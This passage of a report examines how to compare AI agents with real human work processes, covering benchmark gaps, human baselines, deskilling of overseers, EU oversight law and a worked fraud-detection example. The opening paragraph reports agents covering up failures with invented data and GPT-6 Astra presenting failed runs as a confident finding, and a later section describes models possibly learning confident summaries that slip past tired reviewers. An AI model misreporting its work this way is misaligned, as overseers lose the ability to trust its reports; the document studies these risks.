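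The agents in the 2025 study are now old. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that the newest Claude model's remaining weaknesses are no longer mainly "simple errors or hallucinations". A repeat of the study would probably find a much smaller gap in quality. The habit of covering up failure might be harder to detect than to eliminate, though. At Epoch, GPT-6 Astra presented its failed runs as a confident finding, which could mislead a reader as badly as an invented expense, even if the model simply misunderstood its own results.

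### What the tests leave out

A typical test gives one worker a single task, with no interruptions from more urgent jobs, and scores the result. When a test measures people, this favours them, because nurses, clerks and engineers make some of their mistakes while doing several things at once. It probably favours agents less, because copies of an agent can each work on a single task.

Most tests also leave out colleagues and reviewers. At work, someone may notice a wrong account number before the payment goes out, or mention that the wiki page is three years old. The tests instead compare a person and an agent each working alone, which can favor either one. Colleagues catch people's errors, but they may also catch an agent's, unless its mistakes look more convincing or arrive faster than anyone can read them.

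Recovery and consequences are harder to simulate. Nandi and colleagues replaced live systems with stored answers, which made their test repeatable but left agents unable to break or repair anything. Li and colleagues' benchmark counts a wrong bank transfer and a wrong library booking as one failed task each. An employee who had once sent money to the wrong account would treat the two errors differently, and so would an employer.

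The tests also cover an unrepresentative selection of work. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched 43 benchmarks to a US government database of occupations. The tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of American jobs. They estimate that 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involve management. For legal work, the figures are 70% and 0.3%. The benchmarks also largely omit dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

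The researchers suspect that developers choose tasks that are easy to describe and score. That would also explain why procedure-based tests are popular, since a written rule provides both the task and the answer. GDPval covers more kinds of work than most of the other benchmarks, but its tasks fall into fewer than half of the database's 23 job families. An agent's high average across many benchmarks may therefore be a poor predictor of how it would handle a complaint from an angry supplier.

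### Human scores without a method

Even when a benchmark includes a human score, its developers often don't explain where the score came from. The best recent audit, *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers tests in which AI models answer questions about images, not agent tests. Of the 101 benchmark reports it examined, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit.

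The missing details can change the result. The same researchers tested 153 people on 960 questions and varied how long they saw the image and whether they saw the question first. Accuracy differed across these conditions by 14 percentage points overall and by up to 24 on a single benchmark. Of 20 AI models, 13 did better than people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, but only 6 did better than people who read the question first and looked for as long as they wanted. A developer could truthfully describe the other seven as better or worse than humans, depending on which group it tested.

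Agent tests give developers even more freedom, because a person doing a long task may or may not have a deadline, a familiar computer, a bonus for accuracy or an AI assistant. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities that would suit agents too. It asks developers to report:

- who the human participants were and how the developer recruited them
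- how well they performed, and how their test differed from the AI's
- how the developer got them to perform, which would include instructions, time and incentives

The standard says that a developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. It covers only reporting, so a developer could follow it fully and still have tested the wrong people. But readers could at least see if, for example, the human baseline came from a contractor who had never seen the code before.

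### From a score to a real office

A benchmark is most useful for screening. If an agent regularly books driving tests for 15-year-olds in a simplified simulation, the licensing office has little reason to try it on real applicants. The failures also show what to look for in a pilot, such as invented data or skipped lookups, and rerunning the same test can show whether an update has made the agent worse.

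Using the score as an error rate is riskier, because the mix of cases in a test rarely matches the mix in real work. Li and colleagues created their cases by varying which conditions the user meets, so requests that the agent should refuse are common. Suppose half the requests in such a test come from ineligible people, but only 2% of requests at a real office do. The error rates below are invented.

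| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible applicants wrongly booked | 6% | 10% |
| Eligible applicants wrongly refused | 1% | 0.2% |
| Wrong decisions per 1,000 requests in the test | 35 | 51 |
| Wrong decisions per 1,000 requests at the office | 11 | 4 |

Agent A scores higher on the test, but agent B makes fewer than half as many mistakes at the office. However, B books about 2 ineligible people per 1,000 requests, compared with about 1 for A. The office might still prefer A if it considers an ineligible booking much worse than sending an eligible teenager away. It can work this out only if the benchmark's developers publish the two kinds of error separately instead of combining them into a single pass rate.

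SOPBench also lacks the clerks' side of the comparison. It contains the rule the clerks are supposed to follow, but not what share of files they open, how many mistakes they make, or how many of those mistakes a colleague catches before the applicant arrives. To make the comparison, the office has to give the agent and its own clerks the same sample of requests, with the usual checks in place, and count the wrong decisions that remain.

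## Arguments for and against using the real process

When the licensing office gives its agent and its clerks the same requests, with the usual checks in place, it assumes that the agent has to beat the clerks' usual practice. The argument for that assumption is short, but some of the objections to it are serious enough to change what the office should measure.

### The argument

1. A decision to deploy an agent is a choice among the available options.
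2. The option given up is the process as people practise it, not as someone wrote it down.
3. An organisation should compare options by their expected consequences, meaning the possible outcomes weighted by how likely they are.
4. So it should compare the agent with the real process.

Medical researchers already reason this way when they test a new method against usual care. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading, in which two people read each scan. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and AI support cut the reading work by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI. The researchers didn't have to work out how well two perfectly attentive readers would have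 done, because the alternative in Sweden was standard reading by people whose attention sometimes lapses.

However, the argument's first premise allows any number of options, while its conclusion covers only one. The licensing office could also install a simple program that blocks bookings for anyone under the minimum age. Green (2022) points out in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that a government that rejects an algorithm need not keep the status quo. The premises therefore support comparing the agent with every serious option, normally including the real process.

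### A low bar

One objection to using the real process as the baseline is that it rewards an organisation for having neglected that process. In the Sydney hospital, nurses carried out 1% of mandatory double-checks independently. Even a mediocre AI checker might beat that, and the hospital could then stop trying to improve.

The usual reply is that rejecting an agent that does better than a neglected human process leaves the neglect in place. That is true at the time of the decision, but a deployment may last for years, and the human process might have improved in that time.

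For the online shop from the start of the report, the better choice depends on how the engineers' process and the agent change over time. Per 1,000 deletion jobs, the engineers let 14 dangerous mistakes through, the agent working on a copy lets 9 through, and engineers working on a copy would let 6 through. Suppose the shop runs 1,000 jobs a year and would give its engineers the copy after one more year. Over five years, the engineers would let through 14 + (4 × 6) = 38 mistakes and the agent 45, so the agent is the worse choice even though it lets fewer through in the first year. If the shop would never give its engineers the copy, they would let through 70, and the agent would be the better choice. If the agent's mistakes fell by a fifth each year as models improved, its total would be about 30, which is lower than the engineers' total in either case.

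The objection shows that the shop needs a forecast of its real process, and should ask whether buying the agent would cancel a repair that would otherwise have happened. It doesn't justify comparing the agent with an ideal process.

### Duties that common practice does not lower

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court found tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their two tugs had no working radios and missed the storm warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole trade may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Likewise, a firm whose AI agent pays a fraudster may not be able to defend itself by showing that its clerks made the same mistake. Bad driving by the public similarly doesn't lower Britain's "careful and competent" standard for automated vehicles.

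The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applications. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The article doesn't mention how well anyone did the job before, so a company must provide for this oversight even if its recruiters used to skim each application in ten seconds.

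These duties do not apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them partly because the technical standards were late, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products. An agent that deletes old database records probably falls outside both groups.

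The Act sets no minimum catch rate. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. The Sydney hospital had a similar rule, and its nurses met it with primed checks. Johann Laux, who researches the law of human oversight, warned on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast in February 2026 that a company can hand its overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors and tick a box, but would have to test the overseer afterwards to know whether the instructions work. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that the Act concentrates on the developers of AI systems and doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias.

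Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. People mostly can't do the overseeing that the policies expect, and the promise of human oversight makes faulty algorithms look acceptable. Green would require agencies to prove, before they adopt an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that their form of oversight works. Organisations also shouldn't assume that a human check improves the result. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%, though this was a single trial of an old model.

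Legal duties limit an organisation's options, and they apply to the human process as well as the agent. If the invoice firm's current practice is unlawful, the firm can't legally continue it, so the baseline becomes whatever the firm would do to comply. When the law requires a reviewer, the comparison should use the rate at which that reviewer actually catches mistakes, because people don't always perform legal duties well.

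### Problems that people prevent

Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, complain that safety managers learn almost entirely from failures. If a task goes wrong once in 10,000 times, they study that one case and ignore the 9,999 in which people made it go right, often by adjusting to some problem. Hollnagel and his coauthors call this approach Safety-I and the study of everyday success Safety-II. Their criticism is a problem for any comparison based on counting human errors, because the people who make errors also prevent and repair other people's.

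In an invented example, the hospital's doctors make 20 mistakes in 1,000 orders for tests, such as naming the wrong knee. The booking clerks correct 15 of these but make 6 booking mistakes of their own. The agent makes only 4 booking mistakes but corrects just 3 of the doctors' mistakes. As a result, 11 wrong bookings reach patients with the clerks and 21 with the agent, but an observer who counts only booking mistakes will prefer the agent.

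This is a strong objection to a common way of measuring the real process, but it isn't a reason to use a different baseline. Repairs are part of work-as-done, and the written procedure usually leaves them out. For example, no procedure included the parent who supplied a child's warfarin records on an English ward. The hospital can deal with the problem by counting wrong tests that reach patients, whoever caused them. It can also seed errors in the doctors' orders and compare how many the clerks and the agent query.

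Agents may sometimes be better than the hospital's staff at fixing mistakes. An agent with time to read the whole record for every booking might notice an allergy that a busy clerk wouldn't have looked for.

### Equal averages, unequal worst cases

Suppose the invoice firm's clerks send an average of 10 payments a month to the wrong account, and that their mistakes are independent of one another. They would then make more than 20 wrong payments in only about 1 month in 600. Now suppose that an agent makes no wrong payments in 99 months out of 100, but in the other month a fraudster finds a form of email that fools every copy of the agent, and they make 1,000 wrong payments before anyone notices. The agent also averages 10 a month. If each wrong payment loses £2,000, the firm loses an average of £20,000 a month either way, but the agent's bad month costs it £2 million and may put it out of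 business.

A defender of the third premise can answer that it concerns consequences, not error counts. Closing the firm is a much worse consequence than 1,000 separate losses of £2,000 spread over eight years. A firm that takes this into account will keep its clerks, or cap how much the agent can pay out in an hour.

That answer works in principle, but the evidence is hard to get. In a twelve-month pilot, the firm would have an 89% chance of never seeing the bad month, in which case it would conclude that the agent was perfect. This is less of a problem for the real process, which the firm has usually run for years. The firm therefore needs to supplement an agent's record with deliberate attacks and with limits that hold even if the agent fails completely.

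Human mistakes can be correlated too. Three clerks who learned the job from the same outdated page may all make the same error for months. Errors shared by copies of an agent are also easier to correct, since one change can fix every copy, whereas a manager has to retrain clerks one by one.

### Who can answer for a mistake

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that delegation among people depends on a manager being able to ask a subordinate, "do you see why this matters?" Subordinates absorb an organisation's priorities through training and conversation, and a manager can correct a misunderstanding by talking to them. An AI agent will also answer the question, but neither its answer nor the manager's correction reliably changes how it acts next time.

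Baum and colleagues propose putting the priorities in writing before the agent starts. In one example, an agent handles correspondence for the leader of a research group. The leader sets rules, values and conditions under which the agent must refer a message to the leader, inspects what the agent did, and revises the instructions. If the agent sends unpublished results to a journalist, the leader owes an explanation even if the leader wasn't careless, because the leader had the chance to take precautions. Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability.

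Courts can hold organisations responsible in a similar way. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. A victim can therefore still have someone to hold responsible when an organisation uses an agent. But people may blame the wrong person. Laux cites Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone", for a human who absorbs the blame for a machine's failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A clerk who approves 200 of the agent's payments a day, with no time to look at them, is in that position.

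The strength of this objection depends on why answerability matters. If questioning people matters because it prevents repeat mistakes, the consequences will reflect this, and the third premise can stay as it is. But someone refused a benefit or a job may be owed reasons even if giving them wouldn't make the decisions more accurate. An organisation can't fulfil that duty by making fewer mistakes elsewhere. The third premise therefore needs a limit when an agent makes decisions about people, but hardly needs one when it deletes old records.

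### Who picks the baseline

The team that wants to deploy an agent often chooses the human baseline. That team could measure the staff in their worst month, or let the human process deteriorate before comparing the agent with it. Quinn's complaint about staff cuts at Amazon raises the second possibility.

This is a good reason for suspicion, but people can choose any of the other baselines to suit themselves too. The real process has the advantage that someone with no stake in the decision can measure it, which nobody can do with an ideal clerk.

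Measuring the real process's error rate isn't simple, because many mistakes go unreported and an interested party has many small choices to make. The organisation can remove most of these choices by fixing the period, the definition of a mistake and the sample before anyone sees the agent's results. Green would add public review for government agencies. If the deploying team controls both the data and the verdict, a narrow win for the agent should be treated as weak evidence.

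### When the baseline moves

People who rely on an agent may lose the skill and attention that made them useful as its overseers. An organisation may therefore need to measure the human baseline more than once, a possibility that all these objections leave out.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), with industrial plants and aircraft in mind. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires practised skill, but operators get little practice once the work is automated. They also watch badly, because people's attention fades within about half an hour when little happens. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most operator training. Bainbridge also noticed that the first supervisors of an automated plant had usually run it by hand, but their successors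 would not have.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also warn that the problem may reinforce itself, because developers train models partly on what users approve of. If tired users approve anything that comes with a confident summary, models may learn to write confident summaries, which make careful review even less likely. They present this loop as a possibility that nobody has measured. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the person is supposed to follow as they happen.

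#### Measured loss of skill

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied clinics that had introduced AI to point out adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In procedures without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The drop is large, but *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) notes that the study was observational, so different patients or less effort could explain part of it.

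A Norwegian trial found no such drop (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
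|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's performance had changed significantly by the end. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The fall in the earlier study corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, which is below that interval, so the Norwegian result is hard to reconcile with a loss that large. But the two studies measured different growths, and each Norwegian doctor used the AI for only about 70 to 310 procedures. An editorial on a third study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that study's findings reassuring as well.

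The evidence that AI help interferes with learning is stronger, because some of it comes from randomised experiments. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved fraction problems, and some of the people had AI help for the first 12. That group did better until the researchers removed the AI, then solved fewer problems and skipped more than the others. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a similar experiment, in which programmers randomly assigned access to AI mastered an unfamiliar software library less well. It cautions that results like these don't establish a lasting loss of skill. The results do suggest that a company should worry most about its newest reviewers, who may never acquire the skill.

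*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, and that predictions based on their assisted scores were too optimistic. A company that tests its reviewers with their tools switched on may therefore badly overestimate what they could do alone.

#### What moving does to the comparison

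The reviewer's skill and attention affect the agent's side of the comparison first. In the online shop, the agent does better than the existing human process because a colleague catches 70% of its 30 dangerous mistakes. If that rate fell below about 53%, more than 14 would get through and the human process would do better, even though the agent itself was no worse.

Gan and Gan model a case in which reviewers rely on an automated checker that sometimes fails. With the weakest checker in their illustration, the organisation detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With the strongest, the organisation stops paying for practice, and it detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works and 21.5% when the checker first fails. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from a real workplace.

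Even so, they don't show that using the stronger checker is a mistake. If detection stayed at these levels, the stronger checker would find more errors overall unless it was unavailable more than about 19% of the time. Losing a skill matters only to the extent that someone will need it. The weaker checker looks much better if the worst errors arrive during an outage, for instance because an attacker has waited for one.

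Retraining can't fill the gap immediately. Suppose a company needs the equivalent of 10 practised reviewers during an outage, its reviewers lose 10% of their skill each month without practice, and new training doesn't take effect until the fifth month. To have the equivalent of 10 left in the fourth month, the company must start with 10 ÷ 0.9³, or about 13.7.

Some regulators require practice for this reason. Gan and Gan describe the American rule that reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep an active licence, and must complete 40 supervised hours to regain it. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Yet in 2016 government auditors found that the FAA was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots flew by hand, though it had been encouraging them to. Gan and Gan also point out that the EU's AI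 Act requires overseers to be competent but doesn't specify how they should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

An organisation that wants to keep its reviewers' skills should include the cost of practice in the cost of the agent. One day a month without the agent is about 5% of a reviewer's working time. The organisation should also keep its original measurements of the human process. Three years later, staff who have lost practice will be easier for the agent to beat, so a new comparison would make their decline look like an improvement in the agent.

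### Do people hold machines to a double standard?

Some philosophers think people ask more of machines than they could reasonably ask of one another. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) make this case about explanations in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. People can't see into their own brains, and their accounts of their decisions are often unreliable, yet critics often object to algorithms because nobody can see why they reached their decisions. When a clerk says "I paid it because the supplier confirmed the number by phone", a manager accepts that as a reason without asking what happened in the clerk's brain. Zerilli and colleagues argue that algorithms should have to give only reasons of this kind.

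Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, reply that a double standard is sometimes right, and that some situations, including automated transport, call for more transparency from an algorithm than from a person. Some of the earlier objections support this view. A manager knows roughly what mistakes a clerk makes but has much less experience of how an agent fails, and thousands of copies of the agent may share the same fault. A more detailed explanation could help the manager find it. This justifies asking an agent for more detail than a clerk where the detail would reveal or prevent a fault, but not simply because the agent is a machine.

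People also demand more safety from machines. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from either self-driving or human-driven vehicles. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe to be equally accepted. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in a paper also called *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, attribute part of such demands to many people's belief that they drive better than average. People who believe this have a reason to refuse a car that is only better than the average driver, but most of them can't be much better than average themselves.

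Requiring a system to be nearly perfect before using it can lead to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Groves (2017) simulated what would happen if America allowed automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver. In most of their scenarios, this saved more lives than waiting for nearly perfect cars. The result depends on assumptions about how quickly the cars spread and improve, and both could slow if the public stopped trusting the cars after a few shocking crashes.

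Survey answers are evidence about what people will accept, which a company has to consider because customers can leave and voters can ban things. They don't show that the agent is more dangerous than the staff. An organisation may still want a margin of safety before it switches, since its estimate for the agent is usually less certain than its estimate for the people. It should be able to justify the size of that margin, and the survey figure of "four to five times" can't do that because it only measures opinion.

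### Which premises survive

The second premise survives best. No objection gives a reason to think that an organisation gives up its written procedure when it adopts an agent. The first and third need more repair, and the conclusion changes with them:

1. A decision to deploy an agent is a choice among the options that law and professional duty permit, including a repaired human process.
2. The option given up is the process as people practise it, with the problems they prevent as well as the errors they make, and with any changes likely over the life of the decision.
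3. The organisation should compare the options by their expected consequences, including rare disasters and the loss of skills it will need again, while meeting its duties to the people affected.
4. So it should compare the agent with the real process and with every other serious option, using measurements that the team promoting the agent does not control.

Someone who thinks consequences never settle what an organisation ought to do will still reject the third premise. But they would need the second premise, because a person who cares only about duties has to know whether the current process meets those duties.

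## Using the baseline in a deployment decision

To find out whether its current process meets its duties, or how it compares with an agent, an organisation has to measure it.

Take an invented company that receives 10,000 requests a year to change a supplier's bank details, 20 of them from fraudsters. It is considering an AI agent that would compare each request with the supplier's records, make the change or refuse it, and pass doubtful cases to a clerk. The company could take these steps, in this order:

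1. Fix the unit of work and the harms that count. The unit is one request, followed until the first payment has reached the right supplier or the wrong person. The harms are money sent to fraudsters and late payments to suppliers whose genuine requests someone blocked.
2. Observe how clerks handle requests now, including at busy month-ends.
3. Measure the clerks' checks with seeded errors, which here are fake fraudulent requests.
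4. Put human and agent incidents under one definition. A successful fraud counts whether a clerk or the agent approved it, and the company corrects both totals for unreported cases.
5. Describe each option as a whole arrangement, with its checks and the people who carry them out.
6. Include a repaired human process among the options.
7. Decide how large a difference is acceptable before anyone sees the agent's results.
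8. Start small, and measure again after the change.

The company's written procedure requires clerks to phone the supplier on the number already on file and get a colleague's approval. If clerks followed it perfectly, they would catch 95% of frauds. In practice, they are busy, often skip the call, and catch 60%.

Real organisations have had the same problem with this task. In 2020 the city of Fresno, California, sent about $613,737 to a fraudster in two payments. Fresnoland (2024) reports that, according to a grand jury, staff had not followed policies written to prevent this kind of fraud. The Washington Examiner's *California city scammed out of $600,000* adds that staff never checked that the payment form came from the real contractor, and overlooked an email address ending in ".us" instead of ".com".

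A repaired process can also lapse. Security Boulevard's *Scammer Spoofs a City Supplier, Steals $1.5 Million From Baltimore* (2025) describes two payments totalling more than $1.52 million. Baltimore's inspector general found that staff were not using the controls the city had set up after investigations in 2019 and 2022. The invented company should therefore choose a repair that doesn't rely on staff remembering it, such as payment software that rejects a new account number until someone logs a call to the supplier. This enforced call-back would catch 90% of frauds, but would miss some of the rest because a clerk can log a call that never took place.

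### Planting fake frauds

Twenty real frauds a year are too few to measure a catch rate precisely. If clerks catch 12 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. Suppose the company's auditors plant 200 fake requests for each option. They use bank accounts that the company controls and keep a private list of the requests so that they can reverse any change before money moves. The clerks catch 120 of the 200 (95% interval about 53% to 67%), the agent with its checks catches 160 (about 74% to 85%), and clerks trying out the enforced call-back catch 180 (about 85% to 93%).

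Airports have used seeded errors for at least two decades. Software called threat image projection adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. A message then tells the screener whether they caught or missed it (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). The principle is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 remark by Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

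*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,199,838 seeded images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. The software added a threat to 2.9% of bags. The study compared the screeners' scores on these images with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests. When a screener's seeded score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of finding the real item were almost 50% higher, so the scores reflect an ability to find real threats.

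But screeners caught a larger share of seeded images than of real items. Some seeded images look artificial, and screeners may recognise those they have seen before. The company should therefore trust its fake requests more for ranking the options than for predicting how many frauds will get through. Even the ranking could be wrong if the fakes share a feature that an agent notices and clerks don't, such as always naming the same bank.

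Seeding can also change the behavior it measures, because people miss rare targets more often than common ones. Adding 200 fakes to 10,000 requests makes apparent fraud 11 times as common, so the clerks may be more alert than usual and their 60% may be higher than they would normally achieve. The company could avoid this by seeding permanently, as airports do, so that the extra alertness becomes part of the process.

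The airport's data did not include false alarms, but the company also has to count the genuine requests that each option blocks.

### Comparing the options

Suppose each missed fraud costs the company £40,000 and each wrongly blocked request costs £100 in apologies and extra work. The figures in the table are invented and cover one year.

| Option | Frauds missed, out of 20 | Genuine requests blocked | Cost of checking | Total cost |
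|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written procedure followed perfectly | 1 | Unknown | Unknown | Not available |
| Present process | 8 | 50 | £40,000 | £365,000 |
| Agent with its checks | 4 | 300 | £10,000 | £200,000 |
| Enforced call-back | 2 | 100 | £100,000 | £190,000 |

A manager who uses the written procedure as the baseline will reject the agent because it misses four times as many frauds, and the company will go on missing 8 a year with its present process. The agent misses half as many frauds as the present process but twice as many as the enforced call-back.

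Adding the costs makes the last comparison much closer. The call-back is £10,000 cheaper overall, but the agent would be cheaper if a missed fraud cost less than £35,000. The payments in Fresno and Baltimore were hundreds of thousands of dollars each, and losses of that size would strongly favor the call-back. Wrongly blocked requests matter less here, because each would have to cost more than £760 to make the agent more expensive than the present process.

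The company could also use the agent and the call-back together. If their misses were independent, 0.4 frauds a year would get past both, and the total cost would be about £166,000, the lowest of all. If the call-back's two misses were frauds that the agent also missed, the total would be about £230,000. The company can test which estimate is closer by running the same fake requests through both.

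The average catch rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the 200 fakes consist of ten types of fraud, with 20 requests of each. An agent that catches 80% might catch 16 of every type, or it might catch all 20 of eight types and none of the other two. The second agent is far more dangerous because real fraudsters will keep using whatever works, so the company should check the catch rate for each type.

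Fraudsters may also find a pattern that nobody thought to test. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that they find one that always defeats the agent, and that they use it 60 times before anyone notices. This adds an average of £120,000 a year to the agent's cost, bringing it to £320,000. The agent is still cheaper than the present process, but would not be if the chance were above about 7%. In a year when fraudsters did find such a pattern, the company would lose an extra £2.4 million.

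Nobody can estimate that 5% reliably from a pilot, so it makes more sense to limit the losses. The company could hold the first payment to every changed account for a week and write to the supplier at its old address. If that stopped the fraud after 10 payments instead of 60, the average extra cost would fall to £20,000. The call-back needs a similar precaution against fraudsters who first get the phone number on file changed.

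### Setting the acceptable difference

A company may reasonably accept an agent that catches slightly fewer frauds if it saves enough money elsewhere. Compared with the enforced call-back, the agent saves £90,000 in checking but costs £20,000 more in blocked requests. The remaining £70,000 would cover the losses from 1.75 missed frauds, or nearly 9 percentage points of the catch rate. The company could therefore decide in advance to accept the agent only if the test showed it was less than 9 points behind the call-back.

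The agent would fail this test because it caught 10 points fewer than the call-back, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 17 points. It would easily pass a test that required it to beat the present process, because it caught 20 points more than that process, with an interval of 11 to 29.

Medical researchers call such a limit a non-inferiority margin. The Swedish breast screening trial MASAI set a 20% margin for cancers that appeared between screenings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI-supported arrangement passed because 18% is below 20%. With a margin of 15%, it would have failed on the same data,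 so a team that sets its margin after seeing the results can decide whether the arrangement passes.

### What a pilot without failures proves

The MASAI researchers needed a very large trial to get that result because the outcome was rare. Most company pilots are much smaller, and many end without a serious failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addresses the same situation among surgeons who reported operations without any deaths or complications. It recommends using about 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on the risk when nothing has gone wrong in *n* cases, provided *n* is above 30.

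The rule follows from a short calculation. If each case has a probability *p* of failure and the cases are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

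For the company, a failure is a fraud that gets through. The table shows what the company would learn from a pilot with no failures, and how likely such a pilot is under three arrangements.

| Requests in the pilot | Upper bound on missed frauds per 10,000 | Chance of no missed fraud: present process | Chance: agent with its checks | Chance: approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 79% | 89% | 55% |
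| 3,000 | 10 | 9% | 30% | 0.2% |

A perfect record in 300 requests proves almost nothing about the agent. The upper bound on its rate of missed frauds is five times the rate of fraud itself, and an agent that approved every request would have a better than even chance of achieving the same record. If the agent misses no fraud in 3,000 requests, the company can rule out that it approves everything, but not that it is slightly worse than the clerks, who miss 8 frauds per 10,000 requests. To show that the agent misses fewer than 2 per 10,000, the company would need about 15,000 requests without a missed fraud.

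The rule can also make people too cautious. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision makers who use it to compare options may mix two methods. If the company calculated costs from the agent's upper bound of 10 and the clerks' best estimate of 8, the agent would cost £440,000 and the clerks £365,000. The agent would lose the comparison even though it missed nothing in the pilot. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* also argues that cautious bounds can backfire in decisions, and that it is better to use all the available information. For the company, that includes the 200 fake requests, from which it can learn much more about the agent's catch rate than from a few thousand real ones.

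The rule also assumes that the risk stays the same and that someone notices every failure. The risk changes if a new fraud pattern appears after the pilot. To notice every failure, the company has to wait long enough for unpaid suppliers to complain.

### An AI tool tested against real care

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has tested an AI tool called AI Consult against the care its staff actually gave. The tool reads a patient's record while the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. It only gives advice, so it isn't an agent, but Penda had to solve many of the problems that come up in testing one.

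*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool, while the others worked as usual. The study covered 39,849 visits in early 2025. Independent physicians rated 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

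For the clinicians without access, Penda ran the tool in shadow mode, logging its warnings but showing them to nobody. The bank-details company could run its agent the same way and compare the agent's logged decisions with the clerks' decisions. This would risk no money, but it couldn't show how the clerks would behave once they started relying on the agent.

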